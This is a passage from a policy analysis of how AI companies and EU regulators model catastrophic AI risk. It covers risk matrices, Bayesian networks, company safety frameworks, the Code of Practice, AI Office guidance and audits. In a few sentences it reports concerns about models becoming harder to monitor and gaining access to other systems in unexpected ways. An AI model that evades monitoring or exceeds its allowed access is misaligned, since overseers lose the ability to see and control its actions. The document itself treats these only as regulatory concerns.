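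SaferAI's cyber models contain no such change in defences, although its researchers say they could add it. SaferAI also uses a Bayesian network to combine its estimates, but a simpler one. The Berkeley approach is broader but needs more inputs. An outcome with two yes-or-no causes needs four probabilities, as in the table, while one with ten needs 1,024 unless the modeller simplifies. The workshop paper adds that a standard Bayesian network can't contain loops. Such a network therefore can't directly represent attackers and defenders responding to each other.

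Changing from one method to the other would also prevent readers from comparing later reports with earlier ones, because nobody can convert "expected damage rises from €10 million to €23 million" into "the chance of intolerable losses is 25 percent" without more information.

### Scores that rank risks backwards

A company can avoid most of this work by placing each risk in a grid of likelihood and severity. The Code accepts such grids, which are common in government. Touzet and colleagues cite Britain's National Risk Register, which uses one to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks.

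The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that rating risks on a grid of likelihood and severity can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, and a two-by-two grid splits each at 0.5. A risk with likelihood 0.1 and severity 0.65 is rated "medium" because its severity is high, while a risk with 0.375 on both scales is rated "low". But the expected loss, likelihood times severity, is 0.065 for the first risk and 0.141 for the second.

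In both cases likelihood and severity add up to 0.75. Among all risks with that sum, those rated "medium" always have a lower expected loss (below 0.125) than those rated "low" (above 0.125). Someone who used the grid to pick the larger of a "medium" and a "low" risk from this group would therefore be wrong every time, which is worse than choosing at random. Cox warned that this can happen when more severe risks are less likely. AI misuse plausibly follows that pattern, with frequent small frauds and very rare catastrophes.

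A regulator might still reasonably rate the first risk higher if it considers a catastrophe worse than many small losses with the same total, but it should then state that it is giving severity extra weight. In the grid, that extra weight depends on where somebody set the split. If the split were at 0.7 instead of 0.5, both risks would be "low".

Wider scales can reduce the problem. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) provides a workbook that takes assessors through an AI system's hazards and the paths from each hazard to harm. Assessors examine the system's capabilities and knowledge, what its tools and surroundings allow it to do, and the areas of life it could affect, rather than starting from a few chosen attacks. They rate likelihood and severity in broad bands that span orders of magnitude, then combine the two ratings into one of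 ten levels. Murray and colleagues call this approach systematic but think it could produce an overwhelming choice of scenarios.

If each band covered a factor of ten, two risks in the same cell could still differ almost a hundredfold in expected loss. But if assessors numbered the bands and added the two numbers for each risk, a risk that scored two points higher than another could not have a smaller expected loss, though one that scored only one point higher could. Broad bands also suit the evidence better than a precise figure, given how widely the respondents in Parry and colleagues' survey disagreed about the risk of a major outbreak.

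### Several models, and no agreed way to choose

Jackson and colleagues list fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks and other candidate structures for AI risk models, and say there is no agreement on which structure suits which kind of risk. They warn that these choices are hard to revisit, and SaferAI's work shows one reason why. Its experts' answers apply to particular steps and benchmark tasks, so changing the steps means asking the experts again. A single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare combination of skills.

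If the field uses several models side by side, as the workshop's participants expected, someone has to decide how much weight to give each. Weather forecasters give more weight to models with a better record of prediction. Models of AI catastrophes have no such record, so any weights would come from judgement. Agreement between two models is less informative if both rely on the same benchmark and the same nine experts.

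Models can also give very different estimates of damage and still be useful. If one predicts €10 million a year and another €200 million, but both show that email filters would prevent more of it than staff training, a defender knows which to buy first. Such models are much less useful to a regulator deciding whether a risk is acceptable, who needs a cautious upper estimate. The workshop paper suggests that many current methods give something closer to a lower estimate, because they cover only part of what could go wrong. A low estimate from such a model is therefore poor evidence of safety, even if the model ranks defences well.

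### Checks that don't need a catastrophe

Researchers can test parts of these models. To test their review process, Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities with justifications, three of which they had secretly falsified. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, in a field with real attacks to learn from. A reviewer of a loss-of-control scenario would have less evidence to go on.

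Modellers can also predict the results of a trial before it takes place. Murray and colleagues hope to register forecasts for studies of how much AI helps people with hacking tasks. One of their models already predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware group that both steals and encrypts data will carry out many more attacks. Others could check this prediction, since the researchers expect the rise to be large enough for security firms to notice.

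Such a rise would be hard to interpret because AI models and attackers' methods change at the same time. According to the workshop paper, estimates of damage also differ widely between sources, and attacks without AI are becoming harder to identify. Soon, only trials with recruited participants may provide a baseline. Even so, if the predicted rise never came, that would be evidence against the model.

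Both research groups have modelled phishing, so a regulator could give them the same data, ask each to forecast the next year's attacks and losses, and compare the forecasts with what happened. Several rounds of this might show that one method predicts phishing better and justify switching to it for that purpose. The results would be much weaker grounds for choosing a method for engineered pandemics. For those, modelling can show which assumptions matter most and where experts disagree, but it can't show that the estimated probability is right.

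## What company safety frameworks show about convergence on one method

Twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025, and none of the frameworks gave the probabilities that a scenario model or a Bayesian network needs. Most name a few areas of danger, set capability thresholds for them, and attach safeguards to the thresholds. This approach is older than the Code, so its wide use doesn't show that companies took it up to comply, which would meet the first condition for lock-in.

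### From one company's policy to the Code

METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic piloted the first one that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic's policy defined "AI Safety Levels", modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. OpenAI followed in December with a list of risk categories meant as tripwires for catastrophe. Google DeepMind set "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along the main foreseeable paths.

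At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR (2025). They include Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI, and smaller developers such as Cohere and Naver.

The drafters of the Code could therefore draw on many existing company practices. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched company documents for precedents for the safety measures in the Code's third draft. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. Such passages are weak evidence of a shared method, since two companies can mention risk thresholds and mean quite different things. Still, *Mapping Industry Practices* makes it hard to argue that the drafters invented the approach and the companies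 then copied it. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Siméon Campos of SaferAI treats the Code's "safety and security frameworks" as the companies' existing policies under a new name.

Measure 4.1 of the final text then made capability tiers compulsory for the four main risks, so signatories could no longer drop thresholds if they found something better.

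### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks for SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They derived 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each company from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked the scores for consistency across companies. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent.

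The study also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score an imaginary company would get by copying the best existing passage on every criterion. That score is 51 percent overall, but the benefit of copying varies widely.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification, including risk modelling | 16% | 47% |
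| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

Companies could improve their governance a lot by copying each other, because banks and nuclear operators worked out risk committees and audits long ago. They would find little worth copying in risk analysis, where Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods may not exist yet. If so, companies are held back by a lack of knowledge rather than by lock-in. But the study looked only at companies' safety frameworks, and the SaferAI and Berkeley risk models were developed outside them.

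On risk modelling, Meta scored 41 percent and xAI 31 percent, with the rest between 4 and 29 percent. Their approaches have little in common:

- Meta starts from outcomes it wants to prevent, such as an automated takeover of a well-defended corporate network. It describes a scenario for each and lists the capabilities that would make it possible.
- xAI breaks the design of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps. Stelling and colleagues found no other risk model published in a framework.
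- Nvidia multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, apparently without linking the result to any scenario.
- Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of different harms from low to very high, but doesn't rate scenarios.

No company published a probability or severity for any of its risk scenarios, or stated its risk tolerance as a combination of the two. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. Most thresholds also use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining how much uplift is meaningful. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement is a rare exception. A model reaches it if the model lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months.

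These scores need some caution because the criteria come from a risk management framework that Campos, who co-wrote the study, had proposed with others. A low score therefore partly reflects how far a company departs from SaferAI's preferences. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The criteria reward a company for describing a process, whether or not the process is any good, and the study's text and tables disagree by a few points on some scores. These problems don't affect the most important finding for this section, that no scenario template or risk score had spread through the industry by late 2025. Anyone can check this by reading the frameworks.

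A second comparison, *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), reached similar conclusions. It compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. The five frameworks share a broad structure but differ in their terms, their processes and how they define thresholds for the same risk. They rely mainly on model tests and rarely disclose the threat models behind them.

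In aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. AI companies' thresholds are seldom tied to likelihood and severity in this way, so a reader can't tell whether the same level represents as much risk for biological weapons as for automated AI research.

Ziosi and colleagues welcome a move towards common practice, but want future standards to tie thresholds explicitly to severity and likelihood. That would correct the shared weakness before a standard locked it in. Their memo isn't fully independent evidence, because several of its authors, including Campos, work at SaferAI, and the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists Ziosi on its title page as a vice-chair of one of the drafting groups.

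### An example anyone can copy

If companies do converge on a template, a likely source is METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). METR wrote it from the point of view of an imaginary developer and drew mainly on the Code. It is in the public domain, so any company can paste its text into a filing. METR published the earlier version, which was based on the Code's third draft, in English, French and Chinese.

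In the August 2025 version, METR says that the example doesn't necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework. In the November version, it goes further and says it does not believe the document is state of the art, reduces risks to acceptable levels, or represents what METR would recommend if regulation didn't require it. A company that copied the example would be filing a text that METR itself thinks falls short of the Code's standard.

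The November version also has a key that separates passages derived from the Code, passages derived from California's SB 53, and everything else. This is useful because a compliance team could easily mistake METR's suggestions for legal requirements. For instance, the Code requires tiers, but METR notes that it doesn't prescribe the ones in the example.

METR changed some of those tiers within three months. In August, a model reached the tier for automated AI research if it could complete, half the time, machine learning projects that take human experts at least 8 hours. In November, METR raised the figure to 40 hours but kept the alternative test, which is whether the model more than doubles researchers' speed. METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was 11.3 hours on software tasks. If results on those tasks carried over to machine learning projects, Sol would have met the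 August threshold but fallen well short of the November one. Two companies that copied different versions could then disagree about whether Sol reached the tier. For cyberattacks, METR kept its 8-hour tier and added a second one at 40 hours.

The tier for chemical and biological weapons comes closest to the copying in the invented ransomware case. METR observes that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think took precautions because their models might have reached this level. It then presumes that any model with similar benchmark scores has reached it. A company that used the example would therefore base its threshold on models whose developers were unsure they had reached that level. Under METR's example, new evidence, such as a laboratory trial of uplift, could overturn the presumption. Hong and colleagues published such a trial three months after the November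 version, but it was too small to settle the question.

Elsewhere, the example contains little to copy. The Code requires a measurable tier for harmful manipulation, but both versions leave it blank. For estimating probability and severity, the August version promises state-of-the-art methods and repeats the Code's list of formats, but doesn't choose a method. Its sample scenarios, such as a ransomware campaign against several large targets, give the damage as "$X billion".

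No company appears to have said publicly that it used METR's example. This is only weak evidence that none did, because companies don't have to credit a public-domain text and the full frameworks they give the AI Office may never become public. Comparing the wording of published summaries with both versions would be a better check, since the 40-hour tier or the presumption about the three models would be easy to spot if a company had adopted it.

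### What companies have changed since

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks soon after the Code appeared. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) dates the revisions to 20 August and 22 September 2025, respectively. The Code asks for measurable tiers, but both revisions made the public text less measurable. xAI removed specific capability thresholds from its February draft. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

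Google DeepMind kept its Critical Capability Levels but loosened several definitions. It merged two cyber thresholds that had numerical benchmarks into one that had none. For AI research, it had used a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration, but now referred only to "historical rates". Neither company gave a clear justification, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies had learned that the old thresholds were poor or simply wanted more flexibility.

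Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards. This changed what would follow from a bad result. Anthropic also changed how it measures risk. It gave less weight to pass-or-fail results but kept its capability thresholds in a reduced role.

Anthropic had also made such changes before the law applied. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out that Anthropic's safety levels originally described what a model could do and later described the protections it needed. Anthropic had also deleted a promise to plan its finances for a possible pause. It was therefore already revising its framework before the 2026 rewrite, and the new laws at least didn't end the revisions.

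OpenAI instead published a second document in May 2026, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its framework under California's law and as the public summary of its framework under the Code. OpenAI (2026) described its older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The company's method, with its "High" and "Critical" capability levels, therefore carried over.

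The list of risks did change. The new document covers harmful manipulation along with the Code's other three risks, according to Aesop Academy (2026). The Preparedness Framework had dropped manipulation in April 2025, according to Marchetti (2026) in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*. Both accounts are secondary, but they are consistent with SaferAI's study, which found that only Google DeepMind's framework covered manipulation as well as the other main risks. This is the best sign so far that the Code has changed what a company assesses, but it is much weaker evidence about how OpenAI assesses manipulation or whether other companies do it the same way.

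Anthropic also has a document for regulators, its Frontier Compliance Framework from December 2025, but Stelling and colleagues scored the company's voluntary policy because they found it more comprehensive. A company can rewrite its voluntary policy whenever it likes without changing its compliance document, so Anthropic's February rewrite is little evidence of how easily it could change a method that regulators have already seen. If lock-in occurs, it should appear first in the compliance documents.

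California's law gives companies a reason to keep the two apart. It sets fines of up to $1 million for companies that violate their own frameworks, and a precise written threshold makes violations easier to prove. Regulation could therefore encourage vague documents rather than a single method. The revisions by xAI and Google DeepMind would fit this explanation, but both came before the governor signed the law, so it can't fully explain them.

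### Did practice shape the law, or the law practice?

Capability thresholds spread between 2023 and early 2025, before the Code was final. The simplest explanation for why the Code resembles company practice is that its drafters wrote down what companies already did. Companies may also have acted partly in anticipation of regulation, since European lawmakers were negotiating the AI Act throughout 2023 and a developer could hope to influence the rules by having a policy ready. In that case regulation had some effect before it applied, and the dates alone aren't enough to detect it.

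Companies could also have ended up with similar frameworks without copying each other or obeying a law. METR helped to start the practice, catalogued its common elements and then used that catalogue for its example framework. Competition is another possible cause. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed weaker safeguards if a rival had released an equally dangerous model without them, and Google DeepMind's revised framework lets the company weigh its added risk against what competitors have already done. Under such clauses, one company's lower standard can lead others to lower theirs. Collman and colleagues suggest that every company has a reason not to publish probabilities, because honest figures would alarm investors and politicians. This claim about motives is a conjecture, and they also believe that superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster, but it would explain the missing probabilities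 without regulation.

To separate these explanations, a researcher could collect every dated version of every framework since 2023 and record its features. The Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). California's law took effect between those dates. The researcher would learn little from thresholds for biological weapons, which most companies already had, and more from a tier for manipulation, which the Code requires and few companies had. If companies also converged on features the Code does not cover, such as the number of steps in a scenario, imitation or shared consultants would be a better explanation than the Code's text.

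The researcher could then compare companies that signed the Code with companies that didn't. In this invented example, each group has six companies.

| Frameworks with a manipulation tier | Before the Code | A year later | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 4 |
| Non-signatories | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 1 |

If signatories would have changed as little as the other companies without the Code, the Code accounts for three of their four new tiers. But the sample is only twelve companies. If the seven whose frameworks had a tier at the end were chosen at random, at least five would be signatories about one time in eight.

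Comparing companies that signed the Code with companies that didn't would be harder still. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed its safety chapter. Meta was the most notable company to decline as of January 2026, but one company makes a poor control group, particularly since Meta must still comply with the Act. Alibaba and DeepSeek also haven't signed, but SaferAI's study found no published framework from either.

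Even a clear result would establish only that the law caused companies to adopt a method. To test for lock-in, researchers would need to observe what a company does when it comes to prefer a different method. Suppose Anthropic or OpenAI replaced a capability threshold in its voluntary policy with an estimate of expected harm. If the old threshold remained the real basis for decisions in the compliance document, and staff said that changing it would cost too much or alarm the regulator, that would be direct evidence of a switching cost. The Code requires capability tiers anyway, so choices it leaves open would provide clearer evidence, such as which benchmark defines a tier or how experts estimate probabilities. The AI Office can already compare signatories' voluntary policies with their compliance documents, because it receives their full frameworks and each update.

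## What guidance, information requests and audits have fixed so far

The drafters removed much of the detail on assessing systemic risk before they finished the Code and relied more on general principles, according to *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The firm suggested that the Commission might be hoping for a "market-led consensus" on the rest.

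Companies' safety frameworks showed no such consensus at the end of 2025. Since then, the AI Office has begun to explain how it interprets the Code and to ask companies about their practices. This can settle what a general duty means without anyone amending it, as companies copy whatever practices officials have accepted.

### The Signatory Taskforce

The companies that signed the Code set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the Taskforce's purpose as the "coherent application" of the Code. The Taskforce can't create legal duties, and the Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that a signatory may withdraw from the Code at any time. But the AI Office also judges whether companies comply, so they have good reason to listen to it.

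The Taskforce held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026, about two weeks before the Commission could start enforcing the rules. The AI Office explained how providers can analyse how a model is used after release, to support post-market monitoring and add to what they learned from earlier tests, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Such data could improve scenario models, which need an estimate of how many people attempt an attack. For example, a provider could count the accounts that ask for help with ransomware, although the count would miss people who disguise their requests or run a downloadable model on their own computers.

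The German outlet Digital-Magazin, which dates the AI Office's report on the meeting to 3 August, described the same presentation in stronger terms. It reported that providers must now observe how people use their models, and that a company that tests a model only once no longer meets the Commission's expectations. CADE says only that usage analysis can help. The Code already required post-market monitoring, and the presentation added usage analysis as one way to do it. A compliance officer who reads only Digital-Magazin's account might build a system to monitor usage and tell colleagues that it is mandatory.

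The meeting also covered "marginal-risk" clauses, like those in Anthropic's 2025 policy and Google DeepMind's revised framework, which let a company accept more risk if a competitor has already released something comparably unsafe. CADE reports that the AI Office said companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. According to Digital-Magazin, the office also asked how to establish that a rival's model is less safe, but didn't present a final method.

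That gap leaves companies a lot of discretion. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent without AI, 1.5 percent once a rival has released its model, and 1.6 percent after the company releases its own. The company adds 0.1 percentage points if the baseline includes the rival's model, but the two models together add 0.6. The AI Office has narrowed the circumstances in which a company may use the smaller figure, but it has not settled how to estimate either one.

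### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, a Saturday. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed the requests but didn't name the companies.

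One group of requests concerned the safety and security of models, independent external evaluations, and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, which requires them to evaluate their models and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The AI Office therefore probably asked about methods, but nothing in these accounts suggests that it told anyone which risk modelling method to use.

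The requests have more legal force than a Taskforce discussion. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents to check compliance, and companies can be fined for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding. Their title, "Simple request for information", leaves some doubt, because companies may decline to answer a simple request about an AI system. Mondaq does not mention this exception for models. Even a binding request only requires a company to describe its method, not to change it.

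Ordering a provider to change its method would go further than requesting information. The Commission can run its own evaluation of a model under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November, The Future Society and other groups were still urging EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. The groups also wanted the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about test results, because its most demanding rules depend on what providers declare about themselves.

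By then the Commission had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Questions like these work against lock-in, because a company that has changed nothing since an incident must explain why.

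Routine questions could have the opposite effect. If the AI Office asks the same things every year, companies will organise their files around the expected answers, and using a method that doesn't produce them will take extra work. Law firms could speed this up, because a lawyer who has handled requests for several clients knows which answers led to follow-up questions and can advise the next client accordingly, even though the Commission hasn't published the recipients' names.

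### Choosing the evaluators

The Code expects providers to use independent external evaluators in many cases, so the AI Office needs a way to tell who is qualified. On 15 July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and their managerial, financial and operational independence from the provider. The resulting report came out on 21 October. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes it as the AI Office's "current views", which are not binding and may change as the field develops.

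Scoring evaluators can still influence which methods they use. If evaluators earned points for each completed assessment, a team that had run the same benchmark for twelve companies would outscore a team that had designed a better trial and run it once. Providers would hire the first team, which would keep using the same benchmark. The AI Office could avoid this by also giving points for evidence that a method works.

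The AI Office is already using the criteria as a starting point for further work. On 27 November, it invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a company's models, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks which criteria these evaluators should meet beyond the "baseline qualification criteria" from the July workshop. Those criteria were provisional views five weeks earlier and may still change, but anyone who wants a different baseline now has to argue against an existing one.

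Almost everything else about embedded evaluation remains open. The AI Office is asking how much access evaluators should have and for how long, what they may publish, when a company may redact their findings, and who, if anyone, should grade the evaluators. It particularly welcomes proposals from people who have carried out embedded evaluations or plan to do so soon. These people know the practical problems best, but they also have an interest in their own approach becoming the standard.

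### From a general duty to a checklist

Commitment 8 of the Code, which covers responsibility for systemic risk inside a company, is the clearest case so far of a general duty gaining detail. Under Measure 8.1, a provider must assign four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Under the other two measures, it must provide adequate resources and promote a healthy risk culture. On 28 October 2026, the Commission department that houses the AI Office published a report on how to interpret these requirements, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026).

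The report interprets each term by its ordinary meaning, then by the surrounding text and related law, and then by its purpose. It relates the three measures to best practice in other safety-critical industries. Finally, it turns the results into priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. These recommendations can't add duties to the AI Act or to a voluntary code, but a company that ignored them would be departing from a checklist that its supervisor had published.

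Lock-in is a minor concern for this checklist because Stelling and colleagues found more worth copying in governance than in any other part of AI companies' frameworks. Outsiders can also check whether a company has appointed someone to a role. The checklist specifies who is responsible for a risk estimate but not how that person should produce it.

The same procedure could have a much larger effect on Measure 3.3, which requires "state-of-the-art risk modelling methods". Someone interpreting that phrase would probably look at safety-critical industries again and find the event trees and fault trees of nuclear engineering. If the resulting checklist included an item on whether the provider had drawn an event tree for each scenario, it would favour models that follow an attack step by step over Bayesian networks. A company with a good Bayesian network might draw the trees as well, just to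 satisfy the checklist.

### What an auditor can check

Guidance has more influence on a company if someone regularly checks whether the company followed it. That person may check only whether the company kept its own promises, or also whether the promised method is any good. The table shows both kinds of check applied to the "moderate" rating in the invented ransomware case.

| Question for the auditor | Evidence needed | What a "yes" establishes |
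|---|---|---|
| Did staff run the tests and consult ten experts, as their framework promised? | Test logs and the experts' answers | The company followed its own method |
| Would another team give the model the same rating? | A second assessment by people who haven't seen the first | The method is reliable |
| Do models rated "moderate" lead to less damage than models rated "critical"? | Records of harm from many models | The method is valid |

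An auditor can answer the top question today. Answering the middle one costs roughly as much as a second assessment, and nobody can answer the bottom one for catastrophic risks because the records don't exist. This helps explain why compliance reviews receive so much attention. In its annual report for 2025, the research organisation GovAI describes work on independent reviews of whether AI companies follow their safety frameworks. Such a review can reveal that a company skipped its own tests, but a company that carefully follows a poor method will still pass.

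More evaluators alone wouldn't solve this. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that they would still grade companies against standards the companies set. She also argues that better science can't settle every dispute, because people disagree about what "harmful" and "good evaluation" mean.

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. If auditors check only whether a developer follows its own framework, the developer can switch to a better risk model by changing the framework first, and the auditor will then check the new version. The main drawbacks of switching would be the extra work for the auditor and the loss of comparison with the previous year. If auditors must also judge whether the framework is sound, they will have no accepted criterion to use, and many would probably borrow the method they see most often. Requiring this judgement could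 therefore lock in a method faster than checking adherence alone, unless auditors may accept several methods and must give reasons for rejecting one.

California's 2026 auditor law raises the same issue at an earlier stage. Rules on who may audit would influence methods indirectly, as the EU's scores for evaluators could. If training or licensing taught auditors only one way to build a risk model, they would tend to see models built that way as competent work. Teaching them to test unfamiliar models, for instance by varying uncertain inputs, would leave developers more choice of method.

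Companies that signed the White House's voluntary AI accord may have auditors sooner. On 3 December 2026 they met administration officials and agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor could therefore start work before those standards exist, with little to check except what each company had already promised. The controls are meant to ensure, among other things, that models don't gain access to other systems in unexpected ways. Checking this is useful but doesn't require anyone to estimate the probability or severity of harm.

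### The case for fixing methods sooner

Officials have so far mostly avoided prescribing methods, and this has a drawback. In October 2026, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* concluded that the AI Office would find it difficult to compare companies' biological risk evaluations, because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Companies also concentrate on the publicly available version of a model and pay less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, which may give selected users a version with a different biological risk. Regulators also have limited information about what a company does when it finds a problem.

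GovAI made nine recommendations, including a standard format for reporting biological uplift and a rule linking each capability threshold to a specific response. Some of the recommendations depend on new guidance or a revised Code. If companies followed the recommendations, the AI Office could at least see when two firms reached similar results but responded differently.

A regulator may also need to know the total risk from all companies. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a meeting of experts in Oxford, argued that society accepts this risk as a whole rather than company by company. If six companies each put the yearly chance that their model causes a catastrophe at 0.5 percent, the combined chance is about 3 percent, provided the risks are independent. But if three of them report "moderate", two give a benchmark score and one gives a probability, nobody can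 work out a total.

Caputo and colleagues therefore wanted more standardised risk tiers, although they accepted that the science was not mature enough to identify the best approach. They thought that even an imperfect standard would give people something to coordinate on and show where research is needed. They recommended capability tiers only as a last choice, where neither estimates of harm nor scenarios would work. A month later, the Code made capability tiers compulsory for its main risks. This weakens the case for standardising quickly, because an early standard is likely to use whatever people can already measure.

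*The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) makes an economic argument for common evidence. If every country has its own template, a company may have to prepare five different evidence packages about one model. A shared summary would let a regulator in Tokyo or Canberra judge whether a European evaluation was good enough without repeating it. Christoph hopes that meeting the EU's requirements will become the cheapest way to satisfy regulators elsewhere.

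That would save much duplicated work, but it would also create the increasing returns that Arthur described. Each country that accepted the template would make it more useful to companies and harder to replace, since any change would need agreement between governments. The banking reforms stalled over that kind of agreement. Christoph proposes that regulators standardise how companies report their results and leave the choice of method open.

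### Testing the answer on uplift

Christoph's proposed summary would cover the model version, the evaluators' credentials and access, how they drew out the model's abilities, the statistics, the types of hazard, and known limitations. A company could complete it for either a laboratory trial or a benchmark. The summary becomes less neutral between methods when a regulator adds a box for the result.

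Suppose two companies must report biological uplift, and each tests 50 people without its model and another 50 with it. The figures are invented.

| | Succeed without the model | Succeed with it | Ratio | Extra successes per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company P | 5 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 2.0 | 10 |
| Company Q | 30 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 1.5 | 30 |

P's model looks more dangerous if the form requires a ratio, while Q's does if it requires the number of extra successes. Whoever designs the form therefore makes part of the methodological decision, perhaps without noticing. A better form would require the four counts, from which anyone could calculate either figure or a measure proposed later.

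The counts still don't make the studies comparable, because P may have given beginners a hard task and Q may have given biology graduates an easy one. A good form would show that the studies differ, but the regulator could find out which model gives more help only if both companies used the same task with similar people. A regulator that required this would be standardising part of the method. Christoph's answer is therefore right about making reports easier to understand, but only partly right about the comparisons that GovAI wants.

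A company that uses a Bayesian network might report a 10 percent chance of intolerable losses and have no trial participants to count. It can keep its method if the form lets it leave the uplift boxes empty and explain why. But if officials treat an empty box as a deficiency, the company will probably run a small trial to fill it, whether or not the trial provides much evidence about the danger.

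Regulators could reduce these problems by requiring every company to run a single common test alongside its preferred method. Bank supervisors eventually did something similar when they made every bank calculate the standard figure as well as its own. Companies would probably optimise for the common test, so the regulator would have to change it from time to time.

Martino Lena proposes standardising how companies record their judgement calls. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, assuming that a model that declines a dangerous task could have done it. That choice is cautious and defensible, but a model that solves 40 tasks out of 100, refuses 30 and fails 30 would score 70 percent under OpenAI's rule and 40 percent at a company that counts refusals as failures. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to maintain a public list of the points at which companies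 make such choices. Companies would remain free to choose, but would have to state and justify each choice. The list would need frequent additions, because companies might overlook any choice that wasn't on it.

### Formats and procedures, but no risk model

Officials have begun to settle who should be responsible for risk within a company, who counts as a qualified evaluator, and when a company may point to its competitors. But no public document from the AI Office requires or recommends a particular scenario template, method of combining experts' estimates, or formula for a risk score. The closest thing to a fixed method is still the Code's requirement for capability tiers, which predates this guidance.

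The EU has shown in a neighbouring field that it can avoid requiring immature techniques. The first draft of its code on labelling AI-generated content made forensic detection mandatory, but the final version made it optional because the methods weren't mature enough, according to National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union*. Signatories may also use other marking techniques if they can prove that these work equally well. That exception would be harder to use for risk models, because nobody can test a forecast of engineered pandemics the way an engineer can test whether a watermark survives cropping.

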